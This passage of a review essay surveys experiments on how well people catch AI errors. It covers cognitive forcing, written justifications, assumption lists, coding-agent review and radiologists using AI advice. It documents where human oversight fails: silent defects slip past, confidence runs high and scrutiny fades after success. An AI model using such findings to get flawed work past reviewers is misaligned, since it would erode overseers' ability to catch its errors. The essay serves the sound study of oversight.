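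Shaw and Nave's participants were more reluctant to ask, and opened the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. But when people in the first experiment did consult it, they followed 80% of its wrong answers. An on-demand design therefore seems to protect people mainly on the questions where they never ask. That protection is little use to an overseer, who has to look at the AI's output to review it.

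### Withholding part of the reasoning

A designer can also show the suggestion but hold back part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest themselves. In two experiments from 2025, with 264 and 210 participants, people did better with full explanations than with partial ones.

One likely reason is that a gap in an explanation makes it more work to check. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, removing half of the highlighted path would have forced people to think more but would also have hidden some of the errors.

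Fuller explanations don't always make errors visible, however. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw the verdicts it gave from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, and some saw written explanations. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

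Disagreement between the two verdicts had no detectable effect on people's decisions, although the researchers had hoped it would make people look more closely. When the verdicts agreed, people took this as confirmation and accepted the overall verdict more often, even though it was no more likely to be right. Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 42% to 36%. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice by a similar amount, with no clear effect on rejection of wrong advice.

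### Better judgment or more rejection

The car experiment also shows that rejecting advice can lower accuracy when people cannot tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of all trials, rejecting right advice on 20.8% and wrong advice on 9.7%. The interface made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each car, so they had some time to think. Their accuracy ranged from 62% with the verdict alone to 67% with the separate verdicts and explanations, whereas accepting all the advice would have given them 75%.

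Converting the published averages into catch rates, false override rates and sensitivity helps show whether an intervention improves people's judgment or just makes them more willing to reject the AI's advice. The following figures are rough. Those for Shaw and Nave come from their third experiment, which added payment and feedback, and cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

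| Experiment and condition | Catch rate | False override rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, ordinary explanations | 36% | about 28% | 0.2 |
| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing | 52% | about 33% | 0.5 |
| Mishra and colleagues, overall verdict only | 44% | 32% | 0.3 |
| Mishra and colleagues, separate verdicts and explanations | 35% | 23% | 0.4 |
| Shaw and Nave, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.3 |
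| Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.2 |

In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing seems to have made people more willing to reject the AI's suggestions and somewhat better at choosing which ones to reject. This improvement in sensitivity is small and is based on back-calculated averages, so it could be partly noise. Some of the apparent false overrides were probably ordinary mistakes by people who had to pick from ten ingredients.

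In the car experiment, people's sensitivity to whether the advice was right barely changed. Richer displays made them accept more advice, both right and wrong, and their accuracy rose only because most of the advice was right. Greater suspicion alone would have lowered their accuracy.

### Payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants, produced a much larger improvement in sensitivity without a forcing step. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the payment and feedback raised rejection of its wrong answers from 20% to 42% and acceptance of its right answers from 88% to 92%. Forcing in the meal experiment increased rejection of wrong advice but probably reduced acceptance of right advice.

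Payment and feedback also made people better at the puzzles themselves, raising accuracy on a question without the chatbot from 42% to 64%. Anyone who distrusts the tempting answer to one of these puzzles can usually check it with simple arithmetic, so people who tried harder were also better at recognizing wrong advice. Even so, participants given payment and feedback got only 46% right when the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, well below the 64% they got without it.

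Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were worse at resisting wrong advice, while people with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, were better at it. People who enjoy thinking seem to have done better partly because they consulted the chatbot less often. The first experiment showed no clear sign that they rejected more of its answers when they did consult it.

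Participants received both the payment and the feedback or neither, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement. Feedback may have been especially useful here because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people could quickly learn not to trust it. Overseers of a far stronger model would seldom have the chance to learn this way.

This level of performance would also be too low to improve on a very accurate model. With payment and feedback, people who received wrong advice replaced it with the right answer about 37% of the time, and they rejected right advice about 8% of the time. If those rates held for other models, human review would be more accurate than always accepting the advice only while the model was right less than about 83% of the time.

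Payment alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments of Marcoccia and colleagues. In three of them, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. These incentives raised accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points among people with access to AI. Paid participants asked for the AI's advice less often when it was optional, and seem to have overridden it more often.

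Among people without AI, payment made no meaningful difference to accuracy in two of the three experiments. This makes sense because trying harder rarely helps someone remember a detail, such as the color of a turtle, from a film they may never have seen. The two kinds of task thus show both failures of oversight. More effort helped a lot on the puzzles, where people could work out the answer, and much less on the film questions, where they lacked the information.

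### Declining to answer

An overseer who can't tell whether an output is right should say so, and perhaps pass it to someone with more expertise. The film experiments suggest that AI advice makes people much less likely to do this. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

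In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI who were not paid also rated their confidence far higher, at an average of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people working alone. Yet across the experiments without payment, people with AI were right about a third as often as people working alone. They answered more questions and still got fewer right, so some of them must have given up right answers that they would have found by themselves.

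Payment restored only a little of the lost caution. In the third set of studies, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, payment raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%. People without AI declined 41% under the same rule. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so participants should have answered only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI were right on 16% of the questions but answered more than 90% of them.

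This is a warning for any forcing step that ends with a choice between accepting and rejecting. Adding a third option, such as "I cannot verify this", may not help much if people who have just read a fluent answer no longer feel they need it. But the experiments used an AI that was nearly always wrong, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right makes people less likely to decline to answer to the same degree. Answering would also be sensible far more often with a reliable model.

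### Planted errors and short sessions

Most of these experiments used errors that researchers had planted, which can be unusually easy to catch. In the meal experiment, people working alone found the right ingredient on 49% of the questions that the AI got wrong and on 42% of all questions, so the questions it got wrong were no harder for people than the rest. In the tissue experiments, people working alone classified more than 90% of the misleading samples correctly. A reminder to think would help less with the harder-to-catch errors that a far stronger model is likely to make.

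Results on the film questions hint at how this changes as models improve. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on several newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models often got most of the questions right, but they all failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, which was also the one where a viewer was least likely to be able to correct the error.

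The AI was also wrong very often: on a quarter of the meals and cars, about half of the puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. Participants who met a bad suggestion every few minutes had good reason to stay suspicious, whereas an overseer might review hundreds of sound outputs before meeting a bad one. A session of 15 or 20 minutes also leaves little time to get bored or to start clicking through a forcing step out of habit. Even so, Vicente and Matute saw signs of declining scrutiny in their second experiment, where people made more errors on the second five misleading samples than on the first five.

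In other ways, short online sessions may understate how well people would perform at work. Most participants were students or online workers earning a few dollars, and choosing the wrong ingredient would harm nobody. A professional responsible for the outcome might check more carefully, and would usually know more about the subject.

Finally, the participants reviewed a single choice or a few words, which they could reconsider in seconds. They did not have to find one bad step in a long piece of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) came closer to that task by having people review plans written by an AI.

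## Laboratory experiments on reviewing plans, drafts and agents' work

In the meal experiment, each suggestion was one ingredient from a list of about ten, so anyone who doubted it could consider the others. A plan, report or program written by an AI comes with no such list, so the reviewer has to work out what a good version would contain. If the error is an omission, such as a missing step in a plan, the reviewer can read every line carefully and find nothing wrong.

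Reviewers also have to remember more when outputs are long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person who approves an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert would, while keeping track of the agent's goals, its plan and what it has already done. Rejecting a long output also achieves less, because a draft with one bad step is mostly good and asking the AI to try again helps only if the reviewer can say what went wrong. Studies of long outputs therefore often measure whether people can identify the error, which is harder than sensing that there is one.

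### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about the plans an AI writes before it drafts a text. Their 214 online participants, from the UK and the US, did five writing tasks in about an hour. After a short practice task, they analyzed reviews of an app, wrote a persuasive essay, reorganized the minutes of a council meeting and summarized a news article. For each task, they saw the source material, a plan by OpenAI's GPT-4o and a draft that followed the plan.

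The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans, and it carried over into the draft. The plan for the app reviews had a wrong step, the plan for the minutes lacked an essential step, and the plan for the news summary had irrelevant steps. The researchers made these errors plausible so that finding them would take some thought.

Participants rated how ready the output was, went through their group's forcing step, rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to choose a step in the plan and name an assumption the AI had made, either picking from a list or writing their own. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth just clicked a "Proceed" button. The researchers then checked the feedback against the planted errors. They counted accepting a flawed plan or draft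 as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the group that named assumptions and highest in the group that answered the what-if question. The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which here means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. No other difference in overreliance was statistically significant, including the one between people who named assumptions and people who just clicked "Proceed". The test seems to have treated each person's three judgments as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

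A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to interpret. It reports an "accuracy" of 33% for the assumptions question, 42% for both questions, 52% for no question and 58% for the what-if question. These are probably error rates, because the accompanying text describes the low figure as a good result and the analysis also reverses the ranking of the tasks. If so, they favor the assumptions question. However, the analysis reports conflicting p-values (0.002 and 0.33) for the comparison between that question and no question. The assumptions question probably works better than the what-if question, but the evidence that it works better than no question is weak.

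The assumptions question did not seem to make people more suspicious in general. People who answered only that question were also the least likely to find fault with sound outputs, although this difference was not significant. The questions did not make the tasks noticeably harder either, since ratings of overall cognitive load were similar in all four groups. But people who answered both questions found them more mentally demanding than people who only named assumptions did.

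Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked, since they rated the two questions together as the most helpful even though the pair did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues also write that users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each question alone, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question.

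Adding the what-if question did not help. The researchers suggest this is because a second prompt creates more mental work and divides people's attention between two kinds of reflection, without making faults easier to find. The what-if question may also misdirect people. It asks them to start from the step that looks most critical, but they cannot choose a step that is missing, and an irrelevant step is unlikely to look critical. Two of the three planted errors were missing or irrelevant steps.

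An assumption is easier to check, because people can compare it with the instructions or the source material. One interviewee had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin. When the prompt sent them back to a particular step, they realized the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source material.

### Written reasons for accepting a suggestion

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) found a clearer effect from asking people to justify their decisions. Students in a data science course wrote short research proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one drew the wrong conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The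 main comparison covered 129 students. About half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason each time.

Writing reasons raised students' rejection of flawed suggestions from 35% to 59%. Their rejection of sound ones fell from 19% to 14%, which was not a significant change. Sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3, a much larger improvement than forcing produced in the meal experiment. Even so, students who wrote reasons were only about four times as likely to reject a flawed suggestion as a sound one. At those rates, reviewing suggestions would produce more correct decisions than accepting them all only if fewer than about 81% were sound, and half were sound in this experiment.

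Many of the reasons students gave had little substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding", or "extra evidence always nice" about the dubious theory. Others repeated the AI's claim that the new structure would improve the flow. Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions.

The students' success also depended on the kind of flaw. Those who rejected the wrong conclusion usually explained the logical mistake, which they could find by thinking about the text. Those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often just called the change unnecessary. A student would have to know the literature or look up the reference to recognize that it was fictitious.

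It is unclear how much of the benefit came from writing reasons and how much from spending more time. Among students who did not accept everything, those who had to write reasons typically spent about five minutes on their decisions, compared with two minutes for the others. No group had to spend the extra time without writing. The students also had an advantage over many overseers because they had written the proposals and knew what they were trying to do.

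### Active reviewers who missed the error

Agents are harder to oversee because they return finished work, and the overseer may not have followed how they produced it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent defect" that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

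In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not expose the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers traced what people did in the 71 cases with a silent defect and a recorded outcome:

| What happened | Cases |
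|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Did only general extra checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases but fixed only 28 defects, or 39%. They had done extra checking in 37 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. If the six people who relied on the supplied checks had looked further and done as well as everyone else, they would have fixed only two or three more defects. A step that only made people check would therefore have achieved little here. Most needed a better idea of what to test, and some needed help understanding the result.

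Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling when they had missed a silent defect. In 79% of the cases where they left one in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. People who found one silent defect and missed another generally said they had been more thorough on the one they found. They also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), but part of that time may have gone into fixing it.

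Skill seems to have mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although each of these groups had only six or seven people. Frequent use of AI agents was not associated with better results.

A visible failure appeared to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). If scrutiny does fade after one success, overseers of a very reliable model would have little chance to stay alert, since almost every output follows another good one.

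Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often, and they more often recognized it when it was exposed. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

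### Direct questions and lists of assumptions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested something close to showing reviewers exactly where to look. They gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, which is a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. Participants judged whether the assertion was correct and rated how completely it described what the function does. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases.

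These errors can be subtle. In the researchers' example, a function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a set distance. An assertion about it might compare only numbers with different values, and so miss two identical numbers, whose distance is zero. Explanations in plain English did not improve people's judgments overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation at all. The programmers missed half of the errors even though judging the assertion was their whole task.

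Another option is to list an agent's assumptions for the reviewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary action log. One task was to find how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer.

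The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can sometimes choose sensible steps and still make a mistake in carrying one out.

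The researchers then built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, these results are imprecise, but they suggest that an overseer can take a tidy list as evidence that somebody has already checked the work. The checklists in the second study could also repeat an agent's mistakes, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues marked a requirement as met if the agent had logged it as met, even when the log was wrong.

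### When the reviewer lacks the knowledge

A forcing question can make people look again, and it can also tell them what to look for. Asking for written reasons mostly makes them look again, which worked fairly well for the students because they could recognize many of the flaws once they stopped to think. The what-if question also gives people little to check against. The assumptions question helps more, since it produces a specific claim to compare with the task. However, some of that help came from the AI, because GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that participants could choose from.

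A good method can expose errors that people would miss by reading. For example, people can test whether a charge and an equal refund cancel out even if they don't understand the agent's code. An overseer could test a far stronger model's work this way, as long as they know what the result should be and can observe it.

But someone has to think of the right test. In the hardest of the six programming tasks, the agent had to merge class times that overlapped in the same room. Its code also merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only 1 of 12 participants fixed the error, although it is easy to see that a class ending at ten does not overlap with one starting at ten. A question about back-to-back classes would probably have helped, but whoever wrote it would already have had to suspect that kind of mistake. As models take on work that people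 understand less well, anticipating mistakes will get harder for question writers too.

Having the model write the questions does not fully solve the problem. If the model misses an assumption when it makes a plan, it may also leave that assumption off the list. Even the right question would not help a non-specialist judge whether an assumption in a research-level proof was false.

None of these experiments tested errors of that kind. The researchers chose or planted mistakes that a competent person could recognize, and the work was short enough to review in minutes. But the class-times task gives some idea of how confident reviewers might be when an error is nearly impossible for them to find. Participants' average confidence on it was 4.08 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.13 average across all the tasks with silent defects.

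## Studies of clinicians

Unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, clinicians have years of training, and their mistakes can harm patients. If overreliance came mostly from ignorance or indifference, clinicians should be much less prone to it.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

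| Radiologists' experience | Gave the right category when the AI was right | Gave the right category when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right category, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong. The least experienced corrected about 20% of wrong suggestions and abandoned about 20% of right ones. If these rates held across the 40 test cases, the least experienced would have been right about 62% of the time and the most experienced about 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time.

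The two columns compare different mammograms, so harder cases may explain some of the drop. But there is also evidence that radiologists look less carefully when an AI has cleared an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%, and readers' eyes settled on the images less often and for less time. Cognitive forcing is meant to fix this kind of failure, in which readers miss cancers they could often find when they looked properly.

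Wrong advice can also make clinicians suspect a disease that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm. The radiologists looked at the AI's marks before the original scan, which is the reverse of a commitment-first protocol.

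The three least experienced readers rated the harmless spots as certainly normal 63% of the time without the AI and 23% of the time with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers rated 63% of the spots as certainly normal both with and without the AI. Most of the ratings that rose were for spots that the same reader had confidently cleared without the AI, so these readers were giving up their own sound judgments.

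Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's might have helped the readers stick to their own. But the AI also helped the inexperienced readers find 100% of real aneurysms, up from 69%. A forcing step that made them trust their first reading more could have reduced that gain.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more willing to overrule an AI. In a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, Dratsch suggests that automation bias would decrease if users felt accountable for their decisions. But two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the AI's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted them. Another said that such findings unsettle referring doctors, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify disagreeing. A doctor may therefore look carefully, recognize the AI's mistake and still order a follow-up scan.

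Radiologists did better in an experiment when they reviewed someone else's reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists 220 women's mammograms, already marked by either an AI or another radiologist. The reviewers first practiced on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes.

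Across AI and human first readers, the reviewers corrected 48% of wrong readings and overturned about 5% of right ones. These figures are rough because the paper's totals don't all agree, but they imply a sensitivity of about 1.6, better than in the experiments with students and online workers. At those rates, review would improve on any first reader who was right less than about 90% of the time. The odds that a reviewer overturned a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a person. The reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the AI or a person had done the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

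Reviewers also caught some kinds of error more often than others. They removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Overall, they removed about half of the false marks but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. A false mark shows the reviewer where to look, but nothing on the screen points to a missed cancer, just as nothing in a plan points to a missing step.

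Over a third of the women in this experiment had cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in ordinary screening, so the reviewers had more reason than usual to stay alert.

### Checklists and training without AI

Cognitive forcing began as a remedy for doctors' diagnostic errors, but trials in medicine have had mixed results. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized trial of a checklist called SLOW. Volunteers ranging from medical students to senior doctors solved ten short cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. After each case, half of the volunteers had to complete the checklist before continuing. It asked whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst-case scenario would be.

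People who used the checklist solved 2.8 cases on average, compared with 3.1 for people without it, but the difference was not significant. Only 76 of the 300 recruits gave answers complete enough to analyze, and the researchers had wanted about 168. The trial is still evidence against a large benefit. The researchers had hoped for one more right answer in ten, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer right answers to 0.45 more.

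The checklist may have failed because participants did not really use it. Those given the checklist spent about 25 minutes on the cases and the other group spent 23, a difference that also wasn't significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the options to reach the next case.

The researchers also interviewed 20 students and doctors, who thought aloud as they solved the same cases, and most of them used the checklist. The checklist worked much better in these interviews. It led many participants to reframe the problem, and considering the opposite often made their treatment plans safer even when the diagnosis was still wrong. They could hardly click through without thinking while an interviewer listened. But speaking aloud may itself make people reason more carefully, so the checklist may not account for all of the improvement.

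Teaching people to force themselves to think has not worked reliably either. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 senior medical students a 90-minute seminar during an emergency medicine rotation. The students learned about and practiced countering two biases, the tendency to stop searching after finding one problem and the tendency to choose a common diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. Another 46 students had no seminar.

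More than three weeks later, both groups took an exam that included six test cases. Two of the cases had a second problem, such as a dislocated finger joint in a hand with a broken bone. In these cases, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for a second diagnosis. In two cases where the right diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it.

The remaining two cases had only one problem each, to test whether the training would make students search too much. A second problem that did not exist was reported by 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others. Both groups were therefore more likely to look for a second problem when there was none than when there was one. A reminder to search could not help many of these students, because they were already searching but could not tell which findings were real.

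The study does not rule out a modest benefit. Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students at random, and their sample was too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. They also suggest that forcing may help experts, who rely more on intuition, more than novices, who already reason step by step.

Hartigan and colleagues describe a study in which reflection improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but made medical students' diagnoses worse. They suggest that people may need adequate background knowledge before reflection can help. They also cite a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible childhood bipolar disorder. But when researchers told residents simply to slow down, the residents took longer and were no more accurate.

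In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. Even among doctors, therefore, a lack of knowledge limits what forcing can do.

### Biased recommendations in mental health emergencies

In 2026, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with 373 participants who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the meal experiment, participants with a low need for cognition also gained less from forcing, at least in choosing the best replacement ingredient.

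One possible reason is that bias is hard to recognize in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends sending the police to a man in a mental health crisis. The recommendation may be reasonable in itself, so thinking harder about his situation wouldn't reveal a bias. Someone would have to compare many cases to find that the AI recommends the police more often for some groups than for others.

Changing the form of the advice may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical or police help in emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. But when the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their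 decisions stayed unbiased.

A flag leaves people to decide for themselves what to do, so it may have some of the effect of a forcing step without adding one. Since the two experiments were separate, they don't show that flags would have succeeded where the three forcing interventions failed. Flagging also depends on people making fair decisions on their own, as these participants did.

### A safety net in German breast screening

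Germany's breast screening program provides real-world evidence on something close to a commitment-first protocol. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 460,000 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall her for more tests.

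The radiologists could choose to read the images in a viewer with AI from the company Vara, where some of the study's authors worked. The viewer had a feature called the safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the area the AI found suspicious. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used this viewer. The safety net produced the following results:

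| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The program recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The 204 cancers found this way made up about an eighth of all those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, noninvasive form that in some women would never have caused harm.

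The radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the safety net covered, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the AI made no confident prediction. The alerts were also rare, unlike the drug warnings that doctors often override. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts flagged real cancers, but the researchers plan to investigate this after two to three years of follow-up.

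After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI viewer and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women. But this doesn't show that delaying the alert until after the first judgment helps, because no group saw the AI's alerts from the start. Other designs have also increased detection. In MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000.

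The radiologists' first judgments weren't fully independent of the AI either. The viewer's worklist tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before opening the images. If an examination had no tag, they knew the AI had not cleared it.

Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to an ordinary viewer for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's initial lack of a zoom function and the ease of sharing notes with colleagues who used the other software. But switching removed the safety net from the examinations where it was most likely to be needed. Among the women whose radiologists both used ordinary software, the AI rated 3,140 examinations highly suspicious, but no alert could appear. An employer that introduces a forcing step therefore has to make sure that staff can't easily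 work around it and that the approved tool is at least as convenient as the alternative.

The "normal" tag tests human oversight better than the alert does, because radiologists have to catch the AI's mistake when the tag is wrong, while the alert is there to catch their own. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal (1.3 per 10,000). In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had also classed as normal (2.3 per 10,000).

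The gap is in the direction we would expect if the tag made people less careful, and radiologists in the AI group spent a median of only 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal. But both groups sent about 5% of these examinations for discussion, so the tag doesn't seem to have stopped radiologists from raising concerns. There were few cancers and the study wasn't randomized, so chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap.

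### When the AI is much better than the clinician

Clinicians in these studies could recognize many of the errors once they looked. They had confidently ruled out many of the false aneurysms when reading without the AI, and they could find most of the cancers in the eye-tracking study. In the earlier formula, they had a high *k*, the chance of recognizing an error on inspection, and their main problem was *a*, the chance of inspecting it properly. Forcing should help most in this situation, but the checklist produced no measurable benefit, and the successful safety net gave radiologists a specific place to look as well as a reason to look again.

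In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, reviewers corrected only about one in five of the false marks on harmless masses. The errors that a much stronger model still made would probably be more like these, and some would involve signs that no human reader can see.

Clinicians may also lose accuracy by failing to use a stronger model's advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning on written cases in which GPT-4, by now an old model, scored 92% alone. Physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Those with access must have either failed to get the right answers from the model or disregarded many of them. If physicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice, some might defend their diagnosis against better advice, but the trial did not test this.

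The safety net instead relies on the AI to find what the person missed, so it should become more useful as models improve. But when the AI wrongly classes a cancer as normal, no alert appears. The program therefore still depends on radiologists' ability to find cancers without help, which may decline as they use AI. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterward. The study had no randomized comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall.

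In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the doctor or the model was right, which is an advantage over many other fields in which people might oversee a stronger model. A hospital can therefore measure how many errors its doctors catch and tell them what they missed. The German results, however, come from a period when radiologists were still getting used to the system, and Eisemann and colleagues warn that the radiologists' behavior may change as they become familiar with it.

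## Studies of repeated exposure: warnings, alerts and long watches

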